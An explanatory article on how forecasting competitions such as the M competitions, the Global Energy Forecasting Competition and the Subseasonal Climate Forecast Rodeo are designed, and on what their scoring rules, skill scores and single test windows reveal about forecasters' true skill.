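# Real-time forecasting competitions: how they are designed and what they show about forecast skill

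## What a real-time forecasting competition is and what "skill" means

In a real-time forecasting competition, entrants submit forecasts on a fixed schedule, before the outcomes exist, and the organisers score every entry against the same outcomes and benchmarks. Researchers have run such competitions on weather, epidemics, financial markets, electricity demand and company sales, mostly to find out which forecasting methods work. How well the resulting ranking identifies the best forecasters depends on the competition's design and on the definition of "skill".

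On 18 April 2017, entrants in the Subseasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo, a year-long contest that two US government agencies launched, submitted their first forecasts of average temperature in the western United States. Hwang, Orenstein and colleagues built a forecasting system for the contest and describe the task in *Improving Subseasonal Forecasting in the Western U.S. with Machine Learning* (2018). One forecast covered the period 15 to 28 days ahead, which was 3 to 16 May for the first submission. The organisers could not score that forecast until after 16 May, when they would have measured temperatures for the whole period.

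The *issue date*, also called the forecast origin, is the day the entrant submits the forecast and can no longer change it, which is 18 April in that example. The *target period* is the time the forecast covers, here 3 to 16 May. The *horizon* is how far the target period lies ahead of the issue date, here days 15 to 28. A *round* is one issue date with all the forecasts due on it.

A *hindcast* is a forecast made after the event using only earlier data, such as a forecast made today for 3 to 16 May 2017 using only data from before 18 April 2017. Careful researchers imitate live forecasting as closely as they can. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022), a study of US temperature and rainfall, trained and tuned each learning model only on data that a forecaster could have observed on the issue date. Its forecasts are still hindcasts because the researchers designed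 the program after the event. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) tested pre-trained models on the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity. The test hours all came after the models' public release, so the models cannot have trained on them. The researchers do not call the test live because they made the forecasts once the outcomes were in, but they did preregister the comparison, which limits the room for convenient choices afterwards.

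Results from one issue date are weak evidence, since a method may do well in a mild May and badly in a stormy January. *Rolling-origin* evaluation repeats the test over successive issue dates. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail sales forecasts, favours it over a single origin because the average then covers seasonal shifts and changes of level or trend. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) uses a typical design with 48 issue dates, a week apart. On each date, every method forecasts the next 30 days for 38 houses, which gives 54,720 forecasts per method.

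### What the organisers decide

*The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) lists ten design attributes: the scope of the contest; the diversity and representativeness of its data; the structure of the data, meaning how the series relate to one another and whether they come with explanatory variables; the granularity of the data; the amount of data entrants receive; the forecasting horizon; the evaluation setup; the performance measure; the benchmarks; and learning, which covers whether others can reproduce and use the results.

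A competition's scope includes the form its forecasts must take. Makridakis and colleagues mapped 17 past contests and found that 15 asked for point forecasts (a single number) and only five for any estimate of uncertainty. They want future contests to ask for probabilities as well.

The forecast horizon should depend on how the forecast will be used. Water managers need forecasts for the coming weeks, while a shop needs them for the days until its next delivery. Many contests average the error over all horizons, which suits some users badly. Makridakis and colleagues point out that for restocking a store, the error in total sales over the delivery time matters more than the average daily error.

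How often a contest holds rounds affects how much evidence it yields. The Rodeo held a round every two weeks on two-week target periods, so successive periods at the same horizon did not overlap. In the household electricity study, successive 30-day periods share 23 days, and the 359-day test year fits only 11 that do not overlap. All 48 issue dates fall on a Sunday, so every next-day forecast is for a Monday.

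Similarly, the Rodeo's 514 grid points provide far fewer than 514 separate tests, because a warm spell covers many neighbouring points at once.

Organisers also choose the benchmarks that entrants have to beat. Beating a dummy entry, such as a forecast of zero for everything, is little evidence of a method's skill. Makridakis and colleagues ask for benchmarks that include both traditional and state-of-the-art methods, with full specifications. They found that contests on Kaggle, a commercial platform for data-science competitions, had used only naive methods and such dummy entries.

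Some entrants will miss a few rounds over a year, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations. Weather is easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others, so an entrant who skipped the hard rounds could have a better average score than a more skilled forecaster. The organisers can disqualify such an entrant, fill the gap with the benchmark's forecast, or compare each pair of entrants on the rounds they share. None of these options is neutral. Disqualification discards forecasts that may have been good, and filling the gap pulls the entrant's result towards the benchmark's.

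### Real time or withheld data

The most common design is the *withheld-data competition*, in which the organisers take historical series, hide the final stretch, and score entrants' forecasts of it without waiting for new data. Only three of the 17 contests that Makridakis and colleagues surveyed ran live.

Withheld data are popular because the organisers already have the outcomes and entrants need to submit only once. But a single submission tests forecasts on only one window of time, which may not represent the series. Electricity load, for instance, has strong seasonal patterns, so a test on one week is a poor guide to accuracy over the rest of the year. Makridakis and colleagues count the single window as a drawback of M5, a large retail sales contest of 2020. Organisers can reveal the hidden data in steps and ask for new forecasts each time, but this is more work for entrants, more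 of them drop out, and people who missed the early rounds cannot join. One way to avoid these problems is for entrants to submit code, which the organisers then run for as many issue dates as they like.

Hidden data can also leak. Makridakis and colleagues advise against giving dates with the series in a contest like M4 (held in 2018 with 100,000 series of many kinds), because a date may help an entrant work out the later values. Pre-trained models make the problem worse, since their training data may include the values the organisers hid.

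A live contest removes that danger, and it lets entrants use whatever current information they can find. Makridakis and colleagues' claim that leakage becomes impossible and that the contest represents reality perfectly is a little strong, because it depends on when submissions close. *TS-Arena* (2025), a platform for live tests of time-series models, closes each round before the next data point exists. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a similar benchmark, gives models only the history available when the forecast is issued and scores them when the outcomes arrive. The Khepri study also keeps a forward-looking log, but its rule is looser. A scheduled job issues each forecast a few hours after its midnight origin, when some of the 96 target hours have already passed, although the models receive no data from after midnight.

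In a real-time competition, organisers have to collect data as they appear, everyone has to wait for the outcomes, and entrants have to stay motivated for months. Feedback after each round lets entrants learn and improve their forecasts, but it makes the ranking harder to interpret, because an entrant's method may change during the contest.

### What makes a score proper

A good scoring rule gives a forecaster who believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 30% no reason to report any other number. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report gives a worse expected score.

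For a yes/no event the standard example is the Brier score, (q − X)², where q is the forecast probability and X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If the forecaster believes the probability to be p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster cannot change the term p(1 − p), and the term (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, so an honest report gives the lowest expected score. If p is 0.3, the expected score is 0.21 for the honest report, 0.25 for a report of 50%, and 0.30 for a report of "no rain". Absolute error, |q − X|, does not reward honesty in this way. With the same p, the expected error is 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for "no rain", so the forecaster does better by reporting no chance of rain despite believing the chance is 30%.

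Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that forecasters could find it easier to work out what would score well than to analyse the weather. The ranked probability score, which several weather and finance contests use, extends the squared error to ordered categories such as cold, normal and warm. Even a proper score can fail to encourage honest forecasts if the organisers attach the wrong reward to it, such as a prize for first place alone.

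### Three meanings of "skill"

In ordinary speech, a skilful forecaster has a lasting ability and will keep doing better than others in future rounds. This ability can't be observed directly, only inferred from scores, which also reflect luck. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes winning a university contest on the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002 in average Brier score, and concludes that the win was probably luck.

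Forecast evaluators use the word for something they can calculate. *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists, defines accuracy as the agreement between forecast and outcome, and skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. The Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* has the same definition and names the usual standard, the 30-year average or *climatology*. For any score where 0 is perfect, the *skill score* is

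1 − S/S_ref,

where S is the forecaster's average score and S_ref is the benchmark's average score over the same cases. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the benchmark gets 0, and one who does worse than the benchmark gets a negative number.

A skill score depends heavily on the choice of S_ref. In Brier's own data, ten rain forecasts had an average score of 0.19. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are double the modern ones, but the ratio is the same.) A constant forecast of 20%, a guess at the climatology, would have scored 0.44, which gives the forecaster a skill score of 1 − 0.19/0.44 = 0.57. If a rival weather model had scored 0.15 on the same ten occasions, the forecaster's skill score against that model would be 1 − 0.19/0.15 = −0.27.

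An organiser can therefore make every entrant look skilful by picking a weak benchmark. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* notes the general agreement that the benchmark should be the most accurate naive method. It adds that a weighted mix of climatology and persistence (the assumption that current conditions will continue) is more accurate than either alone, but that this finding had hardly affected practice at the time.

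Even climatology can be a misleading baseline. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn that skill scores pooled over places with different climates may differ from the true skill. If it rains on 80% of days in one town and 20% in another, a forecaster who gives each town's own percentage every day has an expected Brier score of 0.16, while the pooled climatology of 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster's skill score is therefore 0.36, even though the forecasts use no information about the particular day.

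Skill scores are also generally improper, as Gneiting and Raftery note, even when the underlying score is proper, because the benchmark's error in the denominator depends on the outcome. The distortion can be large if the organisers calculate a skill score for each forecast and then average. If the benchmark is always a 10% chance of rain, they would divide the forecaster's squared error by 0.81 on a rainy day and by 0.01 on a dry one. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% would then get the best expected score by reporting about 0.5%. The incentive to misreport fades if the organisers average S and S_ref over many independent forecasts before dividing.

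The ratio is also biased in a short contest. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considers two forecasting systems with equally large, independent errors. Over N forecasts, the expected skill score of one against the other is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts when it should be 0. Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between the two average scores, which does not have this bias.

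Meteorologists also use "skill" in a third sense, which the Rodeo's organisers used to rank entrants. Subtracting climatology from the forecast and from the observation at every grid point gives two maps of *anomalies*. Skill in this sense is the cosine similarity of the two maps, also known as the uncentered anomaly correlation. It is 1 when the patterns match exactly and −1 when they are exact opposites. Climatology is the only benchmark in the formula, and the overall size of the forecast anomalies doesn't affect the score.

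Suppose the observed anomalies at three places are +1, +2 and −1 degrees. A forecast of +3, +6 and −3 has the pattern exactly right, so its anomaly correlation is 1, the highest possible. But its mean squared error is 8, against 2 for a forecast of climatology, so its skill score is −3. *Forecast verification* cautions that a good anomaly correlation does not guarantee accurate forecasts. *SubseasonalClimateUSA* (2021), a dataset for the same kind of two-week forecasts, includes both root mean squared error and the correlation-based "skill".

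Most readers want to know about lasting ability, whichever score the organisers publish, and several kinds of evidence bear on it. Contests on withheld past data can cover thousands of series at once, so they are good at showing which methods do well on average, though somebody already knew the outcomes. Live contests test whether a method holds up when entrants must commit to forecasts beforehand, but they produce few rounds, about 26 a year at the Rodeo's pace. In probability models and simulations, the modeller sets each forecaster's true ability and can therefore work out how often the best one wins, which can't be observed in a real contest. Statistical tests use the scores from an actual contest to estimate how often a gap that large would appear between two equally good forecasters.

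## Competitions on withheld past data: from the first M-competition to M5

In a withheld-data competition, the organisers collect historical series, such as the monthly sales of a thousand products, cut the last 18 months off each one and give entrants the rest. Each entrant sends in forecasts for the missing 18 months, all with the same issue date, the last month in the published data. The organisers compare the forecasts with the hidden values, calculate an error for each series, and rank entrants by their average error over all the series. The contest can be over in weeks, although the forecasts cover a year and a half.

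Averaging errors across series only makes sense if the error measure does not depend on the units. Otherwise a product that sells in the millions would dominate the average. Percentage errors avoid this problem, as do scaled errors, which divide the forecast's error by the average error of a naive forecast ("next month will equal this month") on the published data.

The best-known contests of this kind are the M competitions, which take their name from the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis.

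| Contest | Series | Periods to forecast | Main score | Most accurate method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (1982) | 1,001 | 18 months, 8 quarters or 6 years | Several, including mean absolute percentage error | A simple form of exponential smoothing |
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 | As in M1, plus 8 periods for "other" series | Symmetric percentage error | Theta, a simple statistical method |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 | As in M1, plus 13 weeks, 14 days or 48 hours | Average of a symmetric percentage error and a scaled error | Hybrid of a neural network and exponential smoothing |
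| M5 (2020) | 42,840 | 28 days | Weighted scaled squared error | Average of gradient-boosted tree models |

### Simple against complex methods, 1982 to 2018

*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reviews the whole series of contests. M1 had only six contestants (seven, according to a later paper by Makridakis). To general surprise, a simple form of exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values with the most weight on recent ones, beat the much more sophisticated Box-Jenkins approach to ARIMA models. Averaging the forecasts of several methods also improved accuracy. This was hard to reconcile with the common view at the time that each series had one right model, which an expert had to find by inspection.

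M3 had fifteen entrants, some using neural networks and rule-based systems, and simple methods won again. (M2, held between the two, was a small real-time contest on 29 series.) As late as March 2018, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos tested popular machine-learning methods on 1,045 of the monthly M3 series in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*. Eight traditional statistical methods beat them at every horizon and on both error measures.

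M4 partly changed the verdict later that year. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network, and the runner-up used gradient-boosted trees to weight several standard statistical forecasts. Both used *cross-learning*, which means fitting one model to many series at once so that it can pick up patterns they share. But both also included statistical methods, and Makridakis and colleagues note that a plain median of four statistical methods was about as accurate. Bojer and Meldgaard (2021) report in *Kaggle forecasting competitions* that off-the-shelf machine learning did badly in M4.

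Critics thought the M4 data favoured the older methods. *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting* reports that 48% of the series were monthly and only about 5% were weekly, daily or hourly. Practitioners at Google said that machine learning had transformed forecasting for noisy, high-frequency data, which M4 hardly contained. Entrants also had no prices, holidays or other explanatory variables. The organisers designed M5 partly to address these criticisms.

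### M5: 42,840 series of Walmart sales

Walmart supplied the daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten US stores (four in California, three in Texas and three in Wisconsin) from 29 January 2011 to 19 June 2016. The lowest level has 30,490 series, one for each product in each store, and many of them are mostly zeros. The organisers also summed these by product, department, category, store, state and various combinations, up to total sales, which added eleven levels, making 42,840 series in all. Entrants forecast only the lowest level, and the organisers summed their forecasts to get the rest, so the forecasts for different levels always agreed.

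Entrants also received selling prices, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the days on which each state allowed shoppers to use federal food benefits.

For each series, the error measure is

RMSSE = √( average of (y − ŷ)² over the 28 hidden days ÷ average of (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² over the published days ),

where y is actual sales and ŷ the forecast. The denominator is the squared error of the naive forecast that each day will equal the day before. The organisers squared the errors because absolute errors reward forecasts of the median, and the median of a slow-selling product is often zero. Take a product that sells nothing on six days out of ten and one unit on the other four. A constant forecast of zero has an average absolute error of 0.4, against 0.48 for a forecast of 0.4, the true mean. With squared errors the mean wins, by 0.24 to 0.4. A retailer who forecast zero for thousands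 of such products would also forecast zero for their total.

The final score, WRMSSE, is a weighted average of these errors. Each level has one-twelfth of the weight, and within a level each series is weighted by its recent dollar sales. The single series for total sales therefore counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. The top nine levels contain only 154 series but have three-quarters of the weight.

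Kaggle hosted the contest in two phases. From 3 March to 31 May 2020, teams could submit up to five sets of forecasts a day for 25 April to 22 May 2016. The site scored them immediately on a public leaderboard. On 1 June the organisers released the sales for those 28 days, and teams had until the end of June to forecast the next 28 days, 23 May to 19 June 2016, without feedback. Only the scores for this second window, shown on what Kaggle calls the private leaderboard, counted for the final ranking and the $50,000 in prizes.

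The competition drew 5,507 teams from 101 countries. The best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks was a simple method that used software to choose an exponential smoothing model for each product-store series and then added up the forecasts. Only 415 teams (7.5%) beat it. About 48% beat the naive forecast, and 36% beat the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the last season. The organisers calculate that 12.2% would have beaten the best benchmark if every team had entered its best submission, which means that many teams did not choose the best of their own forecasts.

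In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, Kolassa (2021) suggests, half seriously, treating the 7.5% as the prior probability that a new method will beat bottom-up exponential smoothing. We think that is too pessimistic for a serious team. Most teams submitted only once, and nobody knows how many of them then lost interest.

The winner was YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea with little forecasting experience. Im scored 0.520, 22.4% better than the best benchmark (about 0.67). The winners of M3 and M4 had beaten their benchmarks by less than 10%. The next four teams scored between 0.528 and 0.536, and the fiftieth scored 0.576.

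Im used LightGBM, a program for gradient-boosted trees, which builds a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the ones before. Im trained two versions of a model for each store (10), each category within a store (30) and each department within a store (70), making 220 models in all. The *recursive* version forecasts one day, then uses that forecast as an input for the next day, while the *direct* version forecasts all 28 days without using its own output. The final forecast for a product in a given store is the plain average of the six models that apply to it. Im tested the models on the last four 28-day windows of published data, and looked at both the average error and how much the errors varied from window to window. The recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable, so Im kept both kinds.

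Almost all the other top-50 teams that described their methods used LightGBM, but the third-placed team averaged 43 neural networks. Makridakis and colleagues conclude that M5 was the first M competition in which all the top performers used pure machine learning and clearly beat every statistical benchmark.

The top 50 teams beat the benchmark by an average of 40% on total sales, about 23% in the middle of the hierarchy, and 3% on individual products. Kolassa found that the winning entry beat the benchmark on only 58.5% of the series. The runner-up beat it on 6.7%, partly because that team had rounded its forecasts to whole numbers. It still came second because it was very accurate on the few large aggregates that dominate the score. If the organisers had ranked the top 50 by their average rank over all series, the winner would have been 13th and the runner-up 47th. In M4, the same five methods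 led on both the competition score and average rank.

*The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) describes a parallel contest on the same data that asked for probabilistic forecasts. Entrants gave nine quantiles for each series, for example the number that sales had a 97.5% chance of staying below. The organisers scored them by *pinball loss*, which penalises errors in the two directions differently. For a 90% quantile, the penalty is 9 if the outcome is 10 units above the forecast and 1 if it is 10 units below, so entrants get the best expected score by reporting what they believe is the 90% quantile. Kolassa found that reporting the quantiles of each product's past sales was competitive with the top 50 at the product-store level, though it did poorly on the aggregates.

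### One window of 28 days

With tens of thousands of series, an entrant can hardly win by being lucky on a few products. In their review of contest designs, Makridakis and colleagues say that it is practically impossible to win a contest the size of M4 by making random choices. We agree, but having many series does not remove luck that affects them all together. All the M5 series cover the same 28 days, so if shoppers generally spent more than usual in June 2016, every method that tended to forecast high gained on nearly every aggregate. This is less of a problem in M4, because its series came from many sources and did not line up in time. Each series had only one withheld stretch, but those stretches fell in many different periods.

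Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, tested how much the choice of window mattered. They built two LightGBM models with the winner's input variables, one recursive and one direct, and ran them on five consecutive 28-day windows. The last two were the windows behind the public and private leaderboards. For comparison they added a LightGBM model that forecasts sales by department within each store and then divides them among products, and two versions of lasso, a form of linear regression. These are the WRMSSE scores (lower is better):

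| Model | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 (public) | Window 5 (private) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, recursive | 0.597 | 0.669 | 0.658 | 0.477 | 0.660 | 0.612 |
| LightGBM, direct | 0.680 | 0.683 | 0.515 | 0.652 | 0.510 | 0.608 |
| LightGBM, by department | 0.534 | 0.631 | 0.509 | 0.576 | 0.567 | 0.563 |
| Lasso, bottom-up | 0.852 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.661 | 0.669 | 0.696 |
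| Lasso, all levels reconciled | 1.032 | 0.779 | 0.594 | 0.777 | 0.881 | 0.813 |

The first two models are equally good on average, but the recursive one was ahead by 0.175 in the public window and behind by 0.150 in the private one. Both differences are larger than the gap between first and fiftieth place in M5, which was 0.056. The direct model scored 0.510 in the private window, which would have beaten Im's winning score. The model with the best average came first in neither leaderboard window. The team that finished fourth used a variant of the direct model and had not expected to do well, because its own tests on earlier windows had gone badly. Ma and Fildes call the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery".

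They explain that when a model is trained on individual products, its errors can be correlated across products without this showing in the product-level scores. The squared error of a total is the sum of the products' squared errors plus the covariances between every pair of errors, and the training ignores the covariances. Suppose 100 products each have an error variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the total has an error variance of 100. If each pair has a correlation of 0.1, it is 100 + 9,900 × 0.1 = 1,090, so the typical error is more than three times as large, though the product-level scores are the same. This fits the product-store results, where the recursive model came first in all five windows.

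In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) examined the actual entries. They split the product-store series at random into two halves, ranked the top 50 teams on each half with the official score, and repeated this for 76 splits. The average rank correlation between halves was 0.56 for the top 50 and only 0.29 for the top five. When they scored only the product-store level, the correlation was 0.93. Between the first and last 14 days of the private window, the correlation for the top 50 was −0.14.

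The −0.14 is the more striking figure, but the first 14 days are also the shorter horizons, so some teams may really have been better at shorter horizons and others at longer ones, as Hewamalage and colleagues acknowledge. Including only the top 50 teams also lowers the correlation, because a team that did badly in the first fortnight could reach the top 50 only by doing very well in the second. The correlation across all 5,507 teams would surely be much higher, since many could not beat a naive forecast in any fortnight.

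Scaling a method's forecasts by a single multiplier could also change its rank. The teams in second and fifth place had scaled their forecasts to match a trend or a recent average. When Hewamalage and colleagues gave every method the multiplier that would have worked best for it in hindsight, the ranking at the product-store level hardly changed (a correlation of 0.98 with the original), but for total sales the correlation was only 0.62.

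Hewamalage and colleagues themselves think that the broad conclusions, such as the strength of decision trees, are likely to hold despite the single test window, even though the fine ranking is unreliable. In Ma and Fildes's table, which supports this view, the three LightGBM models beat the bottom-up lasso in 14 of 15 comparisons. A careful team could also partly protect itself against the risk of a single window, as Im did by averaging recursive and direct models, whose accuracy moved in opposite directions. Five days before the launch, Makridakis and colleagues sent a journal ten predictions about the results, and most of those about the accuracy of point forecasts came true. This makes it less likely that they fitted their interpretation to the results afterwards.

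Ma and Fildes want future contests to use several rolling test windows. Researchers who reuse the M data can already do this in part. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) uses 13 issue dates on the monthly M4 data and 15 on M5, instead of one. The 15 M5 forecasts each cover 14 days, and all fall inside the original 28 hidden days. They show how a method behaves as its issue date moves, but they add no new period of sales.

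### Do the winning methods win elsewhere?

The Kaggle contests before M5 offer some evidence from other periods. Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed six of them, held between 2014 and 2018. Four were about retail sales, one about visits to Wikipedia pages and one about restaurant visitors. The contests had between 255 and about 210,000 series, with forecast horizons of one to 39 weeks. Cross-learning ensembles tended to beat models fitted to one series at a time, and gradient-boosted trees and neural networks performed strongly. Makridakis and colleagues, who cite the review, say that statistical methods did exceptionally well against machine learning in the early Kaggle contests, and that pure machine learning began to lead only in those that started in 2018. Bojer and Meldgaard used their findings to form nine hypotheses about M5 before its results came out.

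Six contests with different test periods are much better evidence about a family of methods than one contest, and Kolassa argues that the repeated success of boosted trees cannot be due to overfitting alone. They are weaker evidence about individual winners. Kolassa, following Ma and Fildes, points out that Kaggle's format rewards variable forecasts. A team gains little from finishing 20th instead of 50th, so it does better to gamble on a forecast that might put it in the top ten. With thousands of teams, some of these gambles will succeed.

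A second difficulty is that Kaggle entrants copy one another. The public notebooks and discussions for M5 centred on LightGBM, so a LightGBM entry was likely to win even if other methods were just as good. The article *Forecasting with trees* attributes the success of tree methods such as LightGBM in M5 largely to convenience, because they work reliably without much adjustment while neural networks needed skilful tuning. That helps a company that has to produce forecasts every day, but it does not show that tree methods are more accurate than neural networks tuned by experts.

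Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022), in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, note that every M competition has had a different winner. The 17 forecasting experts who answered their survey most often attributed this to the dataset. One expert they interviewed said that the approach that came fourth in M4 came 47th in M5, and considered this a success because 47th of 5,507 is in the top 1%. The result suggests some lasting ability, but it is a single case that was not chosen at random.

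Opinions differ on whether Walmart's sales resemble those of other retailers. Theodorou, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, compared the M5 series with those of two other grocery retailers and found only minor differences. Kolassa objects that Walmart relies on low everyday prices and runs few promotions, which makes its sales easier to forecast by exponential smoothing. If so, machine learning might have a bigger advantage at other retailers. An earlier study of daily sales at a large Greek retailer, which Makridakis and colleagues cite, found that some machine-learning methods beat the established statistical ones, especially with cross-learning. It tested most of M5's benchmark methods but none of the winning entries.

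Better scores may also be worth less to a shop than they seem. Kolassa gives the example of a store that will sell 3 units next week, has none in stock, and can only order in packs of 8. A forecast of 4 is more accurate than a forecast of 6, but both lead the store to order one pack. At a European retailer with 929 products, only 18% came in packs of one. In *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025) used the M5 data to study the costs of holding stock, ordering and losing sales. They also caution that the link between accuracy and inventory results may often be weak.

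### The energy competitions: releasing the hidden data in rounds

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 used past data, but the organisers released it in 15 rounds and asked for new forecasts in each, which made it closer to a live contest than a competition with a single hidden window. According to the design table compiled by Makridakis and colleagues, entrants forecast the electricity load of one utility, the electricity price in one zone, and the output of ten wind farms and three solar plants. They submitted 99 quantiles for every hour. The organisers ranked them by how much their pinball loss improved on a naive benchmark, with adjustments for the simplicity and quality of the entries.

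The load history that entrants could use grew from 50,376 hours in the first round to 60,600 in the last, an increase of 426 days. The rounds therefore covered every season, which is important for electricity because it reveals methods that do well only in mild weather. Entrants forecast only 24 hours of prices in each round, so the whole price ranking is based on 15 days spread over about six months.

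M5 tested methods on 42,840 series in one window, which limits the effect of luck on individual series, while the 2014 energy contest used 15 series and 15 windows, which limits the effect of luck in any one period. Entrants in the energy contest could revise their methods between rounds, as in a live contest, but the outcomes already existed and could in principle have leaked.

In the 2012 energy contest, entrants made point forecasts of load and wind power, with one window for load and 157 short periods for wind. The 2017 contest, which Makridakis and colleagues count as live, began with a qualifying match of six rounds on eight zones. The final match had a single round, in which entrants forecast hourly load at 161 meters for a full leap year (8,784 hours). That is still one test period, but it includes a summer and a winter, which M5's four weeks did not.

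## A year of biweekly forecasts: the Subseasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo

The Subseasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo had 26 rounds, and its entrants forecast weather that had not happened yet, whereas the organisers of the 15-round energy contest in 2014 already held the outcomes. The Bureau of Reclamation, a US agency that manages dams and irrigation water in 17 western states, launched the Rodeo with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Reclamation wanted earlier warning of droughts and wet spells so that its managers could plan how much water to store or release.

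*Subseasonal* forecasts predict the weather about two to six weeks ahead. According to the contest notice in the Federal Register (2016), they are difficult because the weather in weeks 3 to 6 depends both on the current state of the atmosphere, which mostly determines tomorrow's weather, and on slowly changing conditions such as sea temperature, soil moisture and snowpack, which mostly determine next season's. The relative importance of the two varies with the place and the time of year.

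### The rules

Entrants had about three months to build a forecasting system, then two practice rounds. From 18 April 2017 to 3 April 2018 they submitted forecasts every two weeks for average temperature and total precipitation, each for days 15 to 28 (weeks 3-4) and days 29 to 42 (weeks 5-6). Each forecast consisted of 514 numbers, one for each point on a one-degree grid covering the western United States. The organisers ranked entrants separately for each of the four combinations of variable and horizon, by average score over the 26 rounds.

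The organizers set aside $800,000. Each of the four categories had prizes of $100,000, $50,000 and $25,000 for the first three places, and another $25,000 for the best hindcast. To win a place prize, an entrant had to rank high, beat two benchmarks over the year, do at least as well as the government's model in a hindcast, and hand over documented, open-source code that reproduced the submitted forecasts.

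One benchmark was CFSv2, NOAA's dynamical model. For each round, NOAA averaged the 32 forecasts the model had produced over the previous two days, then corrected the result for the model's average error at each grid point in 1999 to 2010. The other benchmark, *damped persistence*, used a regression at each grid point to predict the target period from the weather of the past two weeks. NOAA fitted the regressions to data from 1981 to 2010.

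The required hindcast covered eleven contest-like years between 1999 and 2010, or 286 forecasts per category. Entrants left out one year at a time, fitted their system to the others and forecast the missing year. This is looser than a strict hindcast, because a system could be fitted to data from 2008 and then used to forecast 2003. It was still a useful safeguard, since an entrant who did well in 2017 by luck would probably not also match CFSv2 over eleven other years.

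The contest had heavy requirements and few entrants. Kenneth Nowak, who presented it for Reclamation, reports in *Sub-Seasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo* (Nowak, 2017) that 188 people registered for more information and eight teams entered. He had hoped for more, and wondered whether different incentives, terms or a different platform would have attracted them. Reclamation had to pay only if a team beat the benchmarks.

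### The calendar

Every deadline fell at midnight UTC, as the issue date began. If the issue date counts as day 1, as it does in the calendar that the organisers published for the second Rodeo, the first weeks 3-4 period ran from 2 to 15 May 2017. (Counting from the following day gives 3 to 16 May.) The first five rounds then look like this:

| Issue date | Weeks 3-4 period | Weeks 5-6 period |
|---|---|---|
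| 18 April | 2–15 May | 16–29 May |
| 2 May | 16–29 May | 30 May–12 June |
| 16 May | 30 May–12 June | 13–26 June |
| 30 May | 13–26 June | 27 June–10 July |
| 13 June | 27 June–10 July | 11–24 July |

Within each column the periods follow one another without gaps, so the 26 scores in a category come from 26 separate fortnights.

The two horizons are also exactly one round apart, so entrants forecast almost every fortnight twice. They forecast 16 to 29 May on 18 April, and again on 2 May with two more weeks of data. Each entrant received 104 scores over the contest (26 rounds in four categories), but those scores covered only 27 different fortnights, or 378 days of weather. Because an unusual fortnight could help or hurt the same entrant at both horizons, the scores provide less evidence of skill than 104 independent scores would.

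Entrants had to submit three rounds of weeks 3-4 forecasts before anybody could score the first, because the first forecast period ended just as the third round closed. For weeks 5-6 they had to submit four. In later slides, Nowak showed the standings with ten weeks 3-4 rounds scored but only nine weeks 5-6 rounds, the one-round lag the calendar implies. The deadline for code and documentation, 3 May 2018, came before the last weeks 5-6 period ended.

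### What the cosine score rewards

The score for a round was the cosine similarity of the two anomaly maps:

score = Σ fᵢoᵢ ÷ ( √Σfᵢ² × √Σoᵢ² ),

where fᵢ and oᵢ are the forecast and observed anomalies at grid point i. The 1981-2010 average for the same dates served as climatology.

Suppose there are three grid points, the observed anomalies are +2, +1 and −2 degrees, and the forecast anomalies are +1, +2 and 0. The numerator is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, the denominator is √5 × √9 = 6.71, and the score is 0.60. If the forecaster doubles every anomaly, to +2, +4 and 0, the numerator becomes 8 and the denominator 13.42, so the score is still 0.60. But the mean squared error rises from 2 to 4.33. A forecast of climatology would have had an error of 3, so the original forecast is better than climatology and the doubled one is worse, but the Rodeo would have given them the same score.

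Entrants therefore gained by getting the signs and relative sizes of the anomalies right, especially at points far from normal, but had no reason to get the overall size right. Water managers need the overall size too, because a fortnight half a degree above normal calls for different decisions from one five degrees above.

The cosine does limit how accurate a forecast can be. If a forecaster could rescale the anomalies by the best possible factor, the mean squared error would be (1 − score²) times that of climatology. In the example the best factor is 0.8, which gives an error of 3 × (1 − 0.36), or about 1.9. A forecast with a score of 0.3, higher than any live entrant averaged over the contest year, can have a squared error at most 9% lower than climatology's, which is about 5% lower in the typical error in degrees.

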